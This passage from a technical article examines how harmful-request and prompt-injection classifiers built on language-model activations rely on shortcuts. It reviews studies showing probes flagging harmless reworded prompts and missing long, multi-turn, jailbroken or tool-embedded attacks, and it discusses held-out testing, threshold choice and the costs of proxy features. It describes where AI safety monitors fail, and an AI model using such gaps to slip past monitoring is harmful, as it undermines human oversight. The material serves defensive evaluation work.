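| Harm removed, phrasing kept | Don't flag | 20.6% |
| Harm removed, phrasing changed | Don't flag | 96.0% |
| Harm kept, phrasing changed | Flag | No result |

The edited prompts are harmless, so the probe's 20.6% accuracy means that it wrongly flagged the other 79.4%. These errors are false alarms, whereas the errors on HarmBench and AdvBench in the previous experiment were missed attacks. Wang and colleagues write at one point that a classifier that understood harm should do much worse on the edited prompts. That would be true only if "harmful" were still the right answer, and they make clear in their discussion of the reworded prompts that it isn't.

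The result was similar across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones. Accuracy on the edited prompts ranged from 8% to 37%. In a separate test, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on the phrasing of instructions and on trigger words. The edited prompts support the claim about phrasing quite strongly, since the probes flagged them when little except the phrasing was left. The recovery to 96% is weaker evidence because of the empty row in the table. A probe that classifies any unfamiliar text as harmless would also get the reworded harmless prompts right, and in the earlier experiment the probes did classify most unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless. A developer who repeats the test should also include harmful prompts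 in new phrasing, because a classifier that misses those has only stopped flagging reworded prompts.

They also argue that superficial learning is inherent to probing, because three types of probe failed on the edited prompts in much the same way. But all three had learned from the same data, which probably contained few harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones and so would not have taught any probe to ignore the phrasing.

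Kale and Vishwanath greatly reduced false alarms from prompt injection probes by changing only the training data. They compared each prompt injection with the same conversation without the injection, and with harmless text formatted like an injection. Standard probes on six open models flagged 41% to 80% of the injection-free conversations and 92% to 98% of the lookalikes. After training with such cases as harmless examples, the probes flagged 4% to 27% of the injection-free conversations and 3% to 16% of the lookalikes. With the threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% without the extra data. These results are for applications that appeared in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection depended on the model and on how Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold.

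Wang and colleagues also asked the language models whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. They infer that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use that understanding. They may be right, but the prompts came from the original datasets, where naive Bayes also classifies most prompts correctly. Asking the models about the edited prompts would have been a better test.

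A poor substitution can produce nonsense, which is harmless but unlike anything a user would type, or it can leave the request harmful, so people should check at least a sample of the edits. Wu and Wei took more care to make both versions realistic. They had Claude rewrite harmful requests from 31 sources as a real person might type them, and write a harmless twin of each that kept as many words as possible. For example, they paired a question about which printer can produce passable twenty pound notes at home with the same question about stage money. The twins differed by a median of seven words. If a word kept appearing only in the harmful requests or only in the harmless ones, Wu and Wei had later pairs use it in the other kind.

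Even carefully constructed pairs can give away the answer. Another of their datasets contains true and false statements that differ only in one fact. For statements about people's given names, a classifier could reach an AUC of 0.85 from spelling cues. For example, the true answer for Genichi Kawakami is "Gen'ichi", while the false one is "Angelo". The word-count baseline is therefore also worth running on the edited pairs. If it does much better than chance, the pairs contain a new shortcut.

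### Setting two features against each other

Suppose that all the code in a training set has Spanish comments and names, and all the prose is in English. A classifier meant to recognise code could learn to recognise Spanish instead. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, but testing the classifier on Spanish prose and on code with English comments and names would. If it classifies the Spanish prose as code, it is relying on the language.

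A 2026 study of feature strength ran 1,326 such contests, partly using an automated research scaffold from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It covered 37 features, from language and sentence length to harmful advice and false claims, which formed 663 usable pairs. The study trained on each pair in both combinations, for example English prose against Spanish code, then English code against Spanish prose. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

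The result of a contest is a margin. On each of the two combinations left out of training, the study measured the log-odds that the classifier gave to the class that feature A predicts over the class that feature B predicts, and then averaged the two. It gave every feature a rating s such that

margin(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

This works like the Elo ratings of chess players. If language had a rating of 7 and code a rating of 4, the expected margin would be 3, or odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of language. To test the ratings, the author fitted them with one pair left out and then predicted the winner of that pair. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuned models and 96.5% with probes.

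For probes there is a simple explanation. Suppose the average activation for a passage is μ + a + b for Spanish code and μ − a − b for English prose, where a is the effect of language and b the effect of code. A simple linear probe points roughly along the difference between the two classes, which is a + b. Spanish prose sits at μ + a − b, so its score relative to the midpoint μ is

(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

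Whenever language changes the activations more than code does, the score is positive and Spanish prose is grouped with Spanish code. The effects don't add up this neatly in real activations, but the measured effects still predicted the probe ratings well. They were less predictive for fine-tuned models.

Harmfulness and deception were among the weakest features for both kinds of classifier, while language and leetspeak, in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest. We should therefore expect a classifier to learn the style if harm and a pervasive style always occur together in its training set. Harmfulness was relatively stronger in fine-tuned versions of a 27-billion-parameter model, so the problem may be smaller for the larger models that companies use. The study defined harmfulness as advice that would hurt someone who followed it, which is not quite the same as a request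 for help with an attack.

Prompts that named the intended feature, such as instructions to judge a passage only by its use of numbers, usually made a fine-tuned model rely more on that feature, even where the model had favoured another. They hardly changed a probe that averaged activations over the passage, although the instructions came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed every word.

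David and Fomin put instructions after the user's message and had the probe read the activations at the end of them. Asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. Asking it to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, raised it by 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. So a request to classify can help a probe, but naming the criterion seems to add little to how well the probe ranks prompts. Naming it did help at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, though David and Fomin describe that measurement as noisy.

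When a classifier relies on a stronger feature over a weaker one, more varied training examples can often help it use the weaker one. The feature-strength study added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. The classifier then got the other missing combination right in 69% of cases. Most of the failures involved safety features such as lying. When the study added smaller numbers of counterexamples, the effect depended on their absolute number, not their share of the training data.

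The author thinks at least one of the study's conclusions is probably wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. A human designed the experiments, but AI did most of the coding, and the checks did not include a detailed review of the code. The greatest concern is the data, because one language model wrote the passages, another checked them, and the author read only some of them. The results were also somewhat unstable. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly everything, and retraining sometimes changed which feature the model relied on. A single comparison between two similarly strong features is therefore weak evidence.

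The published ratings may not apply to a misuse classifier. The ratings for probes and fine-tuned models agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The ratings also come from data in which two features always occur together, while real training data has many features that partly overlap. When the study tested six competing features at once, probes and fine-tuned models agreed less.

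Running the contest on the classifier already in use is usually more informative and requires no training. To test whether the classifier relies on professional vocabulary, the developer collects harmless requests that use it and harmful requests that don't. If the classifier flags 60% of the harmless requests and 20% of the harmful ones, it relies on the vocabulary or something correlated with it, regardless of the ratings.

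## Testing on data sources the classifier has not seen

To find out whether a proxy the classifier relies on will keep working, a developer needs test data in which the proxy's link to harm could have changed. The usual test set doesn't provide this, because most developers shuffle their labelled data and set aside a random tenth or fifth. A quirk of whoever wrote the harmful examples then turns up about equally often in both parts. If 90% of harmful training prompts and 2% of harmless ones end in two exclamation marks, the percentages in the test set will be nearly the same, and a classifier that counts exclamation marks will score well.

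Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained the same small language model on two splits of a synthetic dataset. Accuracy was 100% when the test set was a random 10% of the training pool, and 75.5% when three types of attack were left out of training. Labelling every prompt in the second test set an attack would score 66.0%. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. With the three attack types left out, the classifier caught every attack of the types it had trained on, but only 18% of attacks hidden in encodings such as base64 or reversed text.

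Akhi then added 24 attacks of the missing types to the training data. Accuracy on a test set of the remaining attacks and all the harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. But Akhi also wrote new encoded prompts, half of them harmless, and the classifier's accuracy on the harmless ones fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The training data contained no harmless encoded text, so the classifier had learned from the 24 examples to treat encoded text as an attack.

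A held-out test needs unfamiliar harmless data as well as unfamiliar attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks from families absent from training, with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from one pool, so a detector that recognised the pool and flagged everything else would have achieved the same result. The test can't rule this out, though nothing suggests that this detector works that way.

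### What to hold out

The simplest choice is to hold out a whole source, such as one forum, one contractor's examples or one public dataset. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses four jailbreak datasets for training and five others for testing. About 97% of its 3,296 test prompts are jailbreaks, leaving only about 100 harmless ones. A classifier with a 1% false positive rate would flag about one of them on average, so the test can't distinguish a good rate from a mediocre one. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) has three unseen test sets, including one whose harmless prompts contain wording typical of attacks, which makes it useful for exposing detectors that rely on keywords.

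Holding out a later period comes closest to what happens after release. The developer trains on requests from before a certain date and tests on later ones. Piet and colleagues tested their jailbreak detector this way. It helps to report results on exact repeats of old prompts separately, because a classifier can get those right by memorizing them. However, this test only covers changes that happened to occur in the chosen period.

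A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on professional vocabulary can hold out a user group from training, such as all requests from security companies, and test on it. Requests from the same account should all go in either the training set or the test set, or the classifier may just recognise a customer's habits.

A detector's performance can depend heavily on the format of its input. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks. One of them, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. The other two, AgentDojo and τ-bench, consist of the records and confirmations that software tools return to an AI agent. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. The detectors' rankings on these two benchmarks were almost unrelated,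 with a Kendall's tau of 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings.

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains its success on BIPIA. It also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu inserted into τ-bench tool outputs, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's text did not help PIGuard detect it inside a tool output. A developer who buys a detector should therefore ask what its training inputs looked like, as well as whether they overlap with the test.

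### How far performance falls on unseen datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin compared random splits with held-out datasets on a larger scale. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are harmful. The prompts include jailbreaks, prompt injections, direct requests for harmful content, and ordinary emails and instructions. Fomin merged two nearly identical datasets, which left 17, and trained linear probes on the activations of four language models.

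Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains the classifier on 16 datasets, tests it on the seventeenth, and repeats this until every dataset has been the test set. Ordinary cross-validation also rotates the test data, but it splits the prompts at random, so each part contains prompts from every dataset.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out datasets | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
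| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUCs for the smallest model imply a gap of 16.9 points, not 16.5, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. Official test sets were no better than cross-validation at revealing the problem. Their prompts came from the same sources as the training data, so the AUC on Llama was 0.997.

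Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. When each dataset was new to it, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, 90.8% in AdvBench and 42.8% in HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the emails in Enron. The probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. An average over past datasets is therefore a poor predictor of how a probe will perform on a new one.

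Part of the AUC gap may come from shifted scores instead of poor ranking within each dataset. AUC requires both harmful and harmless prompts, but six datasets contain only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, so Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. Those scores may not be on the same scale, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But even on five datasets with a reasonable mix of labels, accuracy was 12.5 points lower than under cross-validation.

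Leaving out one dataset can also be too easy a test if a similar dataset stays in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. A developer who wants to know how a classifier handles a new kind of misuse should hold out all the sources that contain it.

### Coefficient retention

To see which features depend on a particular dataset, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks activations down into a large number of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight. Fomin compared the weight from training on all the datasets with the weights from training without each one. Coefficient retention is the lowest of the resulting ratios:

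r_j = min over i of ( w_j without dataset i ) / ( w_j with all datasets ).

An invented example with three datasets shows how it works:

| Feature | Weight, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to ignore safety rules | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Has an email subject line | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Suppose dataset B consists entirely of malicious emails. A subject line looks like a sign of harm if B is in the training data, but hardly does if B is left out. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention ratio is below 0.5. A negative ratio means the feature's association with harm reversed, and Fomin sets it to zero.

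The result depends heavily on the cutoff. For the Llama classifier, the current cutoff gives the 28% reported earlier for the 50 features with the largest weights, but a cutoff of 0.3 would give 14% and one of 0.7 would give 56%. Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. If B is the only dataset with attacks hidden in emails, a feature that correctly detects those attacks will also lose its weight when B is removed. Conversely, an artefact that all the datasets share will have a retention near 1.

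Fomin distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. A pure dataset shortcut mainly identifies where a prompt came from, such as email formatting that marks a prompt as coming from Enron. A context-dependent shortcut occurs in several datasets and is clearly more common in harmful prompts overall, but that association comes from the particular mix of datasets. One such feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing, though simple counts of how often it occurs under each label would make it look reliable.

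Fomin classed eight of the 14 shortcuts in the Llama classifier as pure and six as context-dependent, but this split depends on the cutoff. A shortcut counted as context-dependent if it was active at least 1.5 times as often in harmful prompts as in harmless ones. With a cutoff of 2, only one would have qualified.

Retention might also improve explanations for reviewers. A standard explanation ranks features by activation times weight, and Fomin multiplied that product by retention to push shortcuts down the list. The top 20 features changed for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. No one has tested whether reviewers find the new lists more useful.

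### Why the standard fixes failed

The activations reveal which dataset a prompt came from. A second classifier, trained to name the dataset, was right 96.6% of the time, when guessing would give 5.6%. Since 11 of the 17 datasets have only one label, knowing the dataset is often enough to know the label. The harm classifier could therefore exploit dataset identity, but this result doesn't show that it does.

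Fomin tried to remove this information from the Llama activations. The method finds the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets and subtracts each activation's component along them. If the columns of V are these directions, at right angles and of length one, an activation h becomes

h′ = h − VVᵀh.

Removing the directions that identify datasets lowered performance on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one set of malicious emails to a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify harm.

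That seems right for this benchmark, but the result may be partly due to the benchmark's composition. If most datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, directions that separate datasets will also tend to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The same method might do less damage if every source contained both kinds of prompts.

Projection was one of seven standard fixes that Fomin tested:

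| Fix | Change on held-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Project out 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weight datasets by the inverse of their size | −1.0 |
| Weight datasets by the inverse square root of their size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts within datasets | 0.0 |
| Set shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

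These changes appear to be in accuracy, so one can't subtract them from the 8.4-point gap in AUC. They are also small, given that the Llama probe's accuracy on held-out datasets was about 82%. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, and the first method's results varied between training runs, so a better version may exist.

In a separate test, removing the 14 shortcuts among the Llama classifier's 50 largest weights changed its AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The shortcuts may be redundant, since a classifier that loses an email's greeting can still recognise the email from its subject line or signature. The test also left other shortcuts in place, as 43% of the 200 largest weights were shortcuts at the same cutoff.

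A suspicious feature may not explain why a classifier fails on new data. Performance can also fall because the new source contains a new kind of harm or because its annotators followed different rules. Developers can test the feature's role by comparing error rates on held-out prompts that contain it and held-out prompts that don't. If the false positive rate is 8% for harmless prompts with professional vocabulary and 1% for other harmless prompts, the vocabulary or something closely related to it is probably involved. If both rates are 5%, the developer should look for another cause.

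### The Gemini probe study as a test design

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed their January 2026 study of cyber misuse probes around the changes they expected after release. They trained on some kinds of data, chose thresholds on fewer, and kept four kinds entirely for the final test:

| Data | Training | Choosing the threshold | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
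| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations over several turns, harmful and harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks applied to attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | No | No | Yes |

Even where a row is marked "yes" for all three stages, the data differ between stages. The ordinary traffic for training came from one Google product, and the traffic for setting the threshold and testing came from another. The threshold data contained no coding prompts, while the test data contained only coding prompts. Kramár and colleagues made long prompts by attaching whole code repositories to short requests. They found that, despite the new format, 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks matched short attacks in the training data, and they excluded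 those from the clean evaluation.

Each classifier's threshold minimised a weighted average of its error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble attacks 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary prompts therefore raises this average as much as ten extra points of missed attacks on a set of attacks. The weights differ because attacks are rare and because blocking an occasional harmless question about security is more acceptable than blocking an ordinary request.

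The table gives the error rates of five classifiers on some of the test sets:

| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 7.6% |
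| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

The mean linear probe scores every token (roughly a word or part of one) and averages the scores. Suppose 50 tokens of an attack score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but about −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which is almost the same as for a prompt with no attack. Testing only on short prompts would not reveal that the probe misses attacks in long ones.

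Taking the maximum instead of the mean solves that problem but creates another, because a long harmless prompt contains many tokens that could each score highly. The rolling attention probe is a compromise that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

No method was best on every test set. The overall ranking also depended on the weights, which Kramár and colleagues changed once after seeing early results. Missed attacks originally had a weight of 1, which put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind seven other classifiers. It ranked first under the final weights. An attention probe was among the best under the original weights even though it missed 92% of long attacks. A developer should therefore check the error rate on each test set before relying on an average.

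The study also tested a cascade in which the language model judges only the requests that the probe is unsure about. The best version made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the language model's cost. It sent about 8% of requests to the language model according to the main results, or about 3% according to an appendix. The error bars are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

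A cascade protects against a shift only when the probe's score is uncertain. If the probe gives a long attack a confidently low score, the cascade never sends it to the language model. The share of uncertain requests in real traffic may also differ from the share in a test set that is full of attacks.

### A safety classifier that scored 0.834 and then 0.448

Another, independent example comes from PAN, a series of text analysis competitions. In one 2026 task, entrants received a user's query and an AI model's written reasoning, and had to classify the reasoning as safe or unsafe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned language model, XLM-RoBERTa, had a macro F1 score of 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the official test. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the results across labels.

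The organisers' test data differed sharply from the training data. Training texts had 40 to 56 reasoning steps in a single language, while test texts averaged five steps and covered more than 15 languages. The other trained classifiers also did worse:

| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.448 |

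The decision trees and a simple rule based on refusals did worse on the test than the model with the best validation score, although Condrey writes that this model had the worst test score. Validation separated the weak methods from the stronger ones but ranked the top two in the wrong order.

Condrey did better by splitting the task into two questions that depended less on length and language. A language model judged whether the query was harmful, and a list of phrases in 22 languages detected refusals. The system labeled the reasoning unsafe if the query was harmful and there was no refusal. This scored 0.640, and a version that combined more signals scored 0.660 and took third place. Condrey lists test scores for seven methods, so the best score may be slightly inflated if those scores were used to choose the method.

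Counting how often each feature takes a value other than its default can show, without labels, which features are missing from new data. Condrey did this for a related task, telling human from AI solutions. The heading "Final Answer" appeared in 93.6% of the relevant training texts and in none of the test texts, so a classifier that relied on it lost a major cue. But a feature that still appears may no longer predict the label. Condrey also added seven measures of vocabulary, chosen because they apply to any text, and they raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009.

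### Limits of held-out tests

A data source the classifier has not seen may still differ from real traffic. Public datasets often consist of tidy, self-contained instructions, and a threshold set on them can produce more false positives than intended on real prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, and then ran the detectors on prompts from real chatbot users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the language model it monitored.

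Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detector then missed more attacks. On Llama-3, it caught only 0.2% of one family of jailbreaks, despite an AUC of 0.918 for that family. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator could use. Developers should therefore report recall for each source at the threshold they intend to deploy. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) does part of this by applying a single threshold to all 16 of its benchmarks. Choosing a new threshold for each test set would hide the kind of failure that Tehabsim and colleagues found.

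Testing on a held-out dataset can overestimate or underestimate how well the classifier will do on real traffic. The held-out dataset will be easier than real traffic if all the available datasets come from similar methods, and harder if they are stranger than anything users send. The best remedy before release is to test on a sample of real requests with reliable labels. Monitoring live traffic after release can reveal some of the remaining differences.

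Once the developer uses a data source to choose a model, that source is no longer unseen, and the chosen model's score on it tends to be too high. Suppose 20 versions of a classifier all have a true recall of 60%, and the developer tests each on 400 harmful prompts. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 64.6% on average, despite being no better than the others. In practice the versions share many errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

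Both large studies have this problem to some degree. Fomin chose which layer of the models to read by its accuracy on held-out datasets, so the reported gaps may be slightly too small. Kramár and colleagues used some long prompts in an automated search for probe designs, although the main comparison treats long prompts as test data. They also varied the cascade's thresholds and plotted the results on the test set, which they consider acceptable because they varied only one parameter.

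A developer with enough sources can use some for training, use others to compare versions and choose thresholds, and save at least one for a final test after those choices are made. If that test leads to more changes, the next version needs a new source for its final test.

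## Weighing the cost of dropping a feature against the cost of keeping it

Held-out tests can show that a proxy's link to harm may fail, but not whether the classifier would work better without the proxy. To decide whether to drop it, a developer needs to estimate what would be lost by keeping or dropping it, and how likely the link is to change.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical month, 10,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A content signal, such as asking how to get into someone else's account, appears in 80% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. A proxy, the name of an attack tool, appears in 70% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. The two occur independently within each group. Each missed harmful request counts as 5 units of harm and each false alarm as 1.

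| Content signal | Tool name | Harmful | Harmless | Cost of flagging | Cost of not flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5,600 | 990 | 990 | 28,000 |
| Yes | No | 2,400 | 18,810 | 18,810 | 12,000 |
| No | Yes | 1,400 | 48,510 | 48,510 | 7,000 |
| No | No | 600 | 921,690 | 921,690 | 3,000 |

Flagging costs less than not flagging only in the top row, so a classifier that keeps the proxy should flag a request only when both features appear. Its total cost is 990 + 12,000 + 7,000 + 3,000 = 22,990. A classifier without the proxy can't tell the top two rows apart and should flag both, at a cost of 29,800. Keeping the proxy saves 6,810 a month because it prevents 18,810 false alarms, even though it lowers recall from 80% to 56%.

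If attackers name their tools less often and the proxy's rate among harmful requests falls from 70% to 30%, the classifier that requires both features catches only 24% of harmful requests, and its cost rises to 38,990. The cost of the classifier without the proxy stays at 29,800.

How far the link has to weaken before dropping becomes cheaper follows from a short formula. Let p be the share of harmful requests that name a tool, and r the share of harmless ones. Keeping the proxy costs

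50,000 × (1 − 0.8p) + 19,800 × r.

Setting this equal to 29,800 gives the break-even points:

- With r still at 5%, keeping is cheaper as long as p stays above 53%.
- With p still at 70%, keeping is cheaper as long as r stays below 39%.
- If p will either stay at 70% or fall to 30%, keeping has the lower expected cost as long as the probability of the fall is below 43%.

The proxy can thus tolerate a large change among harmless users, from 5% to 39%, but only a moderate one among attackers. This difference is specific to the example. The developer should work out both limits, since the worrying change may come from either group.

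The 43% figure applies only if nobody notices the fall. If the team would notice it and refit the classifier, the decision depends on how long that takes. Compared with dropping the proxy, keeping it saves 6,810 for each month the link is intact and costs an extra 9,190 for each month the fall goes unnoticed. Keeping it is therefore better if the link lasts at least 1.35 months for every month that the fall would go unnoticed.

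The result in this example also depends on the costs, which are a matter of judgement. If a miss cost between about 8 and 35, flagging on the content signal alone would minimise the total cost even with the proxy available, so keeping or dropping the proxy would make no difference. Above about 35, flagging requests with either feature would minimise the total cost. The proxy could then only add flags, so a fall in its rate could not push recall below the content signal's 80%, but could mean that the extra false alarms were no longer justified. The base rate matters too. With a miss cost of 5, the proxy would again add nothing if harm made up more than about 1.6% of traffic.

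### Splitting the loss into three parts

You can make the same comparison for any classifier that outputs a probability. In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) split the total bias of a prediction into the sum of an incomplete information bias and a transfer bias. The incomplete information bias is the difference, for the same input, between the best prediction on the new data from all available features and the best prediction on the new data from a chosen subset. The transfer bias is the difference between that subset prediction and the prediction of a model that learned from the same subset on the old data.

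For squared error, this leads to an exact split of the loss. Let X be all the features, A the ones the classifier uses, and q the chance of harm given those features, on old or new data. If the classifier has learned q_old(A) perfectly, its average loss on the new data is

E[q_new(X) (1 − q_new(X))] + E[(q_new(X) − q_new(A))²] + E[(q_new(A) − q_old(A))²].

The cross terms average out to zero because q_new(A) is the average of q_new(X) over all new inputs with the same A. The first term is unavoidable uncertainty, which exists because some requests with identical features are harmful and others are not. The second is the error from missing information, and it is zero if the classifier uses every feature. The third is the transfer error, and it is zero if the features in A predict harm as they did before.

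In the invented example, after the fall to 30%, a request with the content signal but no tool name has a true chance of harm of 22.9%. The classifier that kept the proxy still puts it at 11.3%, a transfer bias of 11.6 percentage points. The classifier without the proxy puts it at 28.8%, which is 5.9 points too high because of missing information. Given the costs, flagging is worthwhile above one chance in six (16.7%), so the classifier without the proxy correctly flags the request, while the one that kept it wrongly does not.

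The costs can be divided up in the same way:

| | Unavoidable cost | Missing-information cost | Transfer error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall, proxy kept | 22,990 | 0 | 0 | 22,990 |
| Before the fall, proxy dropped | 22,990 | 6,810 | 0 | 29,800 |
| After the fall, proxy kept | 29,800 | 0 | 9,190 | 38,990 |
| After the fall, proxy dropped | 29,800 | 0 | 0 | 29,800 |

After the fall in the proxy's link to harm, dropping it loses no useful information, because even a classifier refitted on the new data with both features would flag on content alone. Developers usually measure the effect of dropping a feature by removing it and checking how much worse the classifier does on validation data from the old distribution. If the feature's link to harm then weakens, the loss will be smaller than they measured.

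### Why one loss has a ceiling and the other does not

A classifier limited to stable features has no transfer error, so its loss can't grow without limit. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers are trained to minimise. Cross-entropy is −log f for a harmful request with score f, and −log(1 − f) for a harmless one. The paper studies users who change their features to get a better decision, but the split of the loss does not depend on why the data changed.

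In their model, some features directly affect the outcome. A hidden variable U also affects it, and a spurious feature is informative only because it depends on U. For misuse, U could be the user's purpose, and the spurious feature a tool name that people with a bad purpose tend to mention. Let g be the true chance of harm given the causal features and U, f the classifier's score, and f* the score of the best classifier of the same kind on the new data. The loss is

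E[H(g)] + E[KL(g ‖ f*)] + E[g log(f*/f) + (1 − g) log((1 − f*)/(1 − f))].

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and KL measures how far one probability is from another. The terms are again, in order, unavoidable uncertainty, missing-information cost and transfer error. Unlike Magliacane and colleagues, Góis and colleagues compare the classifier with one that knows U, so even a classifier that uses every recorded feature has some missing-information cost.

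For a classifier that uses only the causal features, the transfer error is zero, because the chance of harm given those features has not changed and f and f* are therefore the same function. The missing-information cost is the amount of information U would add to the prediction, so the ceiling is the entropy of U.

There is no such upper limit on the loss of a classifier that also uses the spurious feature. If nearly all harmful training requests named a tool, the classifier may give a harmful request that doesn't name one a score of 0.001, which is a loss of about 10 bits. A score of one in a million is a loss of about 20 bits. If such requests become common, the average loss can be arbitrarily large.

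The ceiling on the ideal causal classifier's loss doesn't show that the classifier is useful. For a yes-or-no label, the ceiling is one bit, which is also the loss of a classifier that gives every request a score of 0.5. With a base rate of 1%, a classifier that gives every request a score of 0.01 would have a loss of only 0.08 bits.

The lack of a ceiling is also less worrying because it comes partly from the loss function, whereas a decision to flag or not flag has a limited cost. In the invented example, the worst possible change would be for every harmless request to name a tool and no harmful one to do so. Keeping the proxy would then cost 69,800, a little over twice the cost of dropping it.

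The ceiling also depends on Góis and colleagues' assumption that nothing changes the hidden variable, which may not hold. Zuo and Wang (2026) point out in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* that if a hidden cause of the outcome shifts, the link between the observed causes and the outcome shifts too, even though the underlying mechanism is the same. For example, the link between network scanning and harm depends on the mix of purposes behind the scanning. If that mix changes, limiting the classifier to content would not avoid transfer error.

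### From the worst case to the likely case

Zuo and Wang's main example shows how the same proxy can help under one shift and hurt under another. An outcome Y has an observed cause C₂ and a hidden cause C₁, and a proxy X carries information about the hidden one:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

Both causes and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. On such data, the best linear prediction from both observed variables is 1.5·C₂ + 0.5·X, and the best prediction from C₂ alone is C₂. The resulting mean squared errors are easy to calculate:

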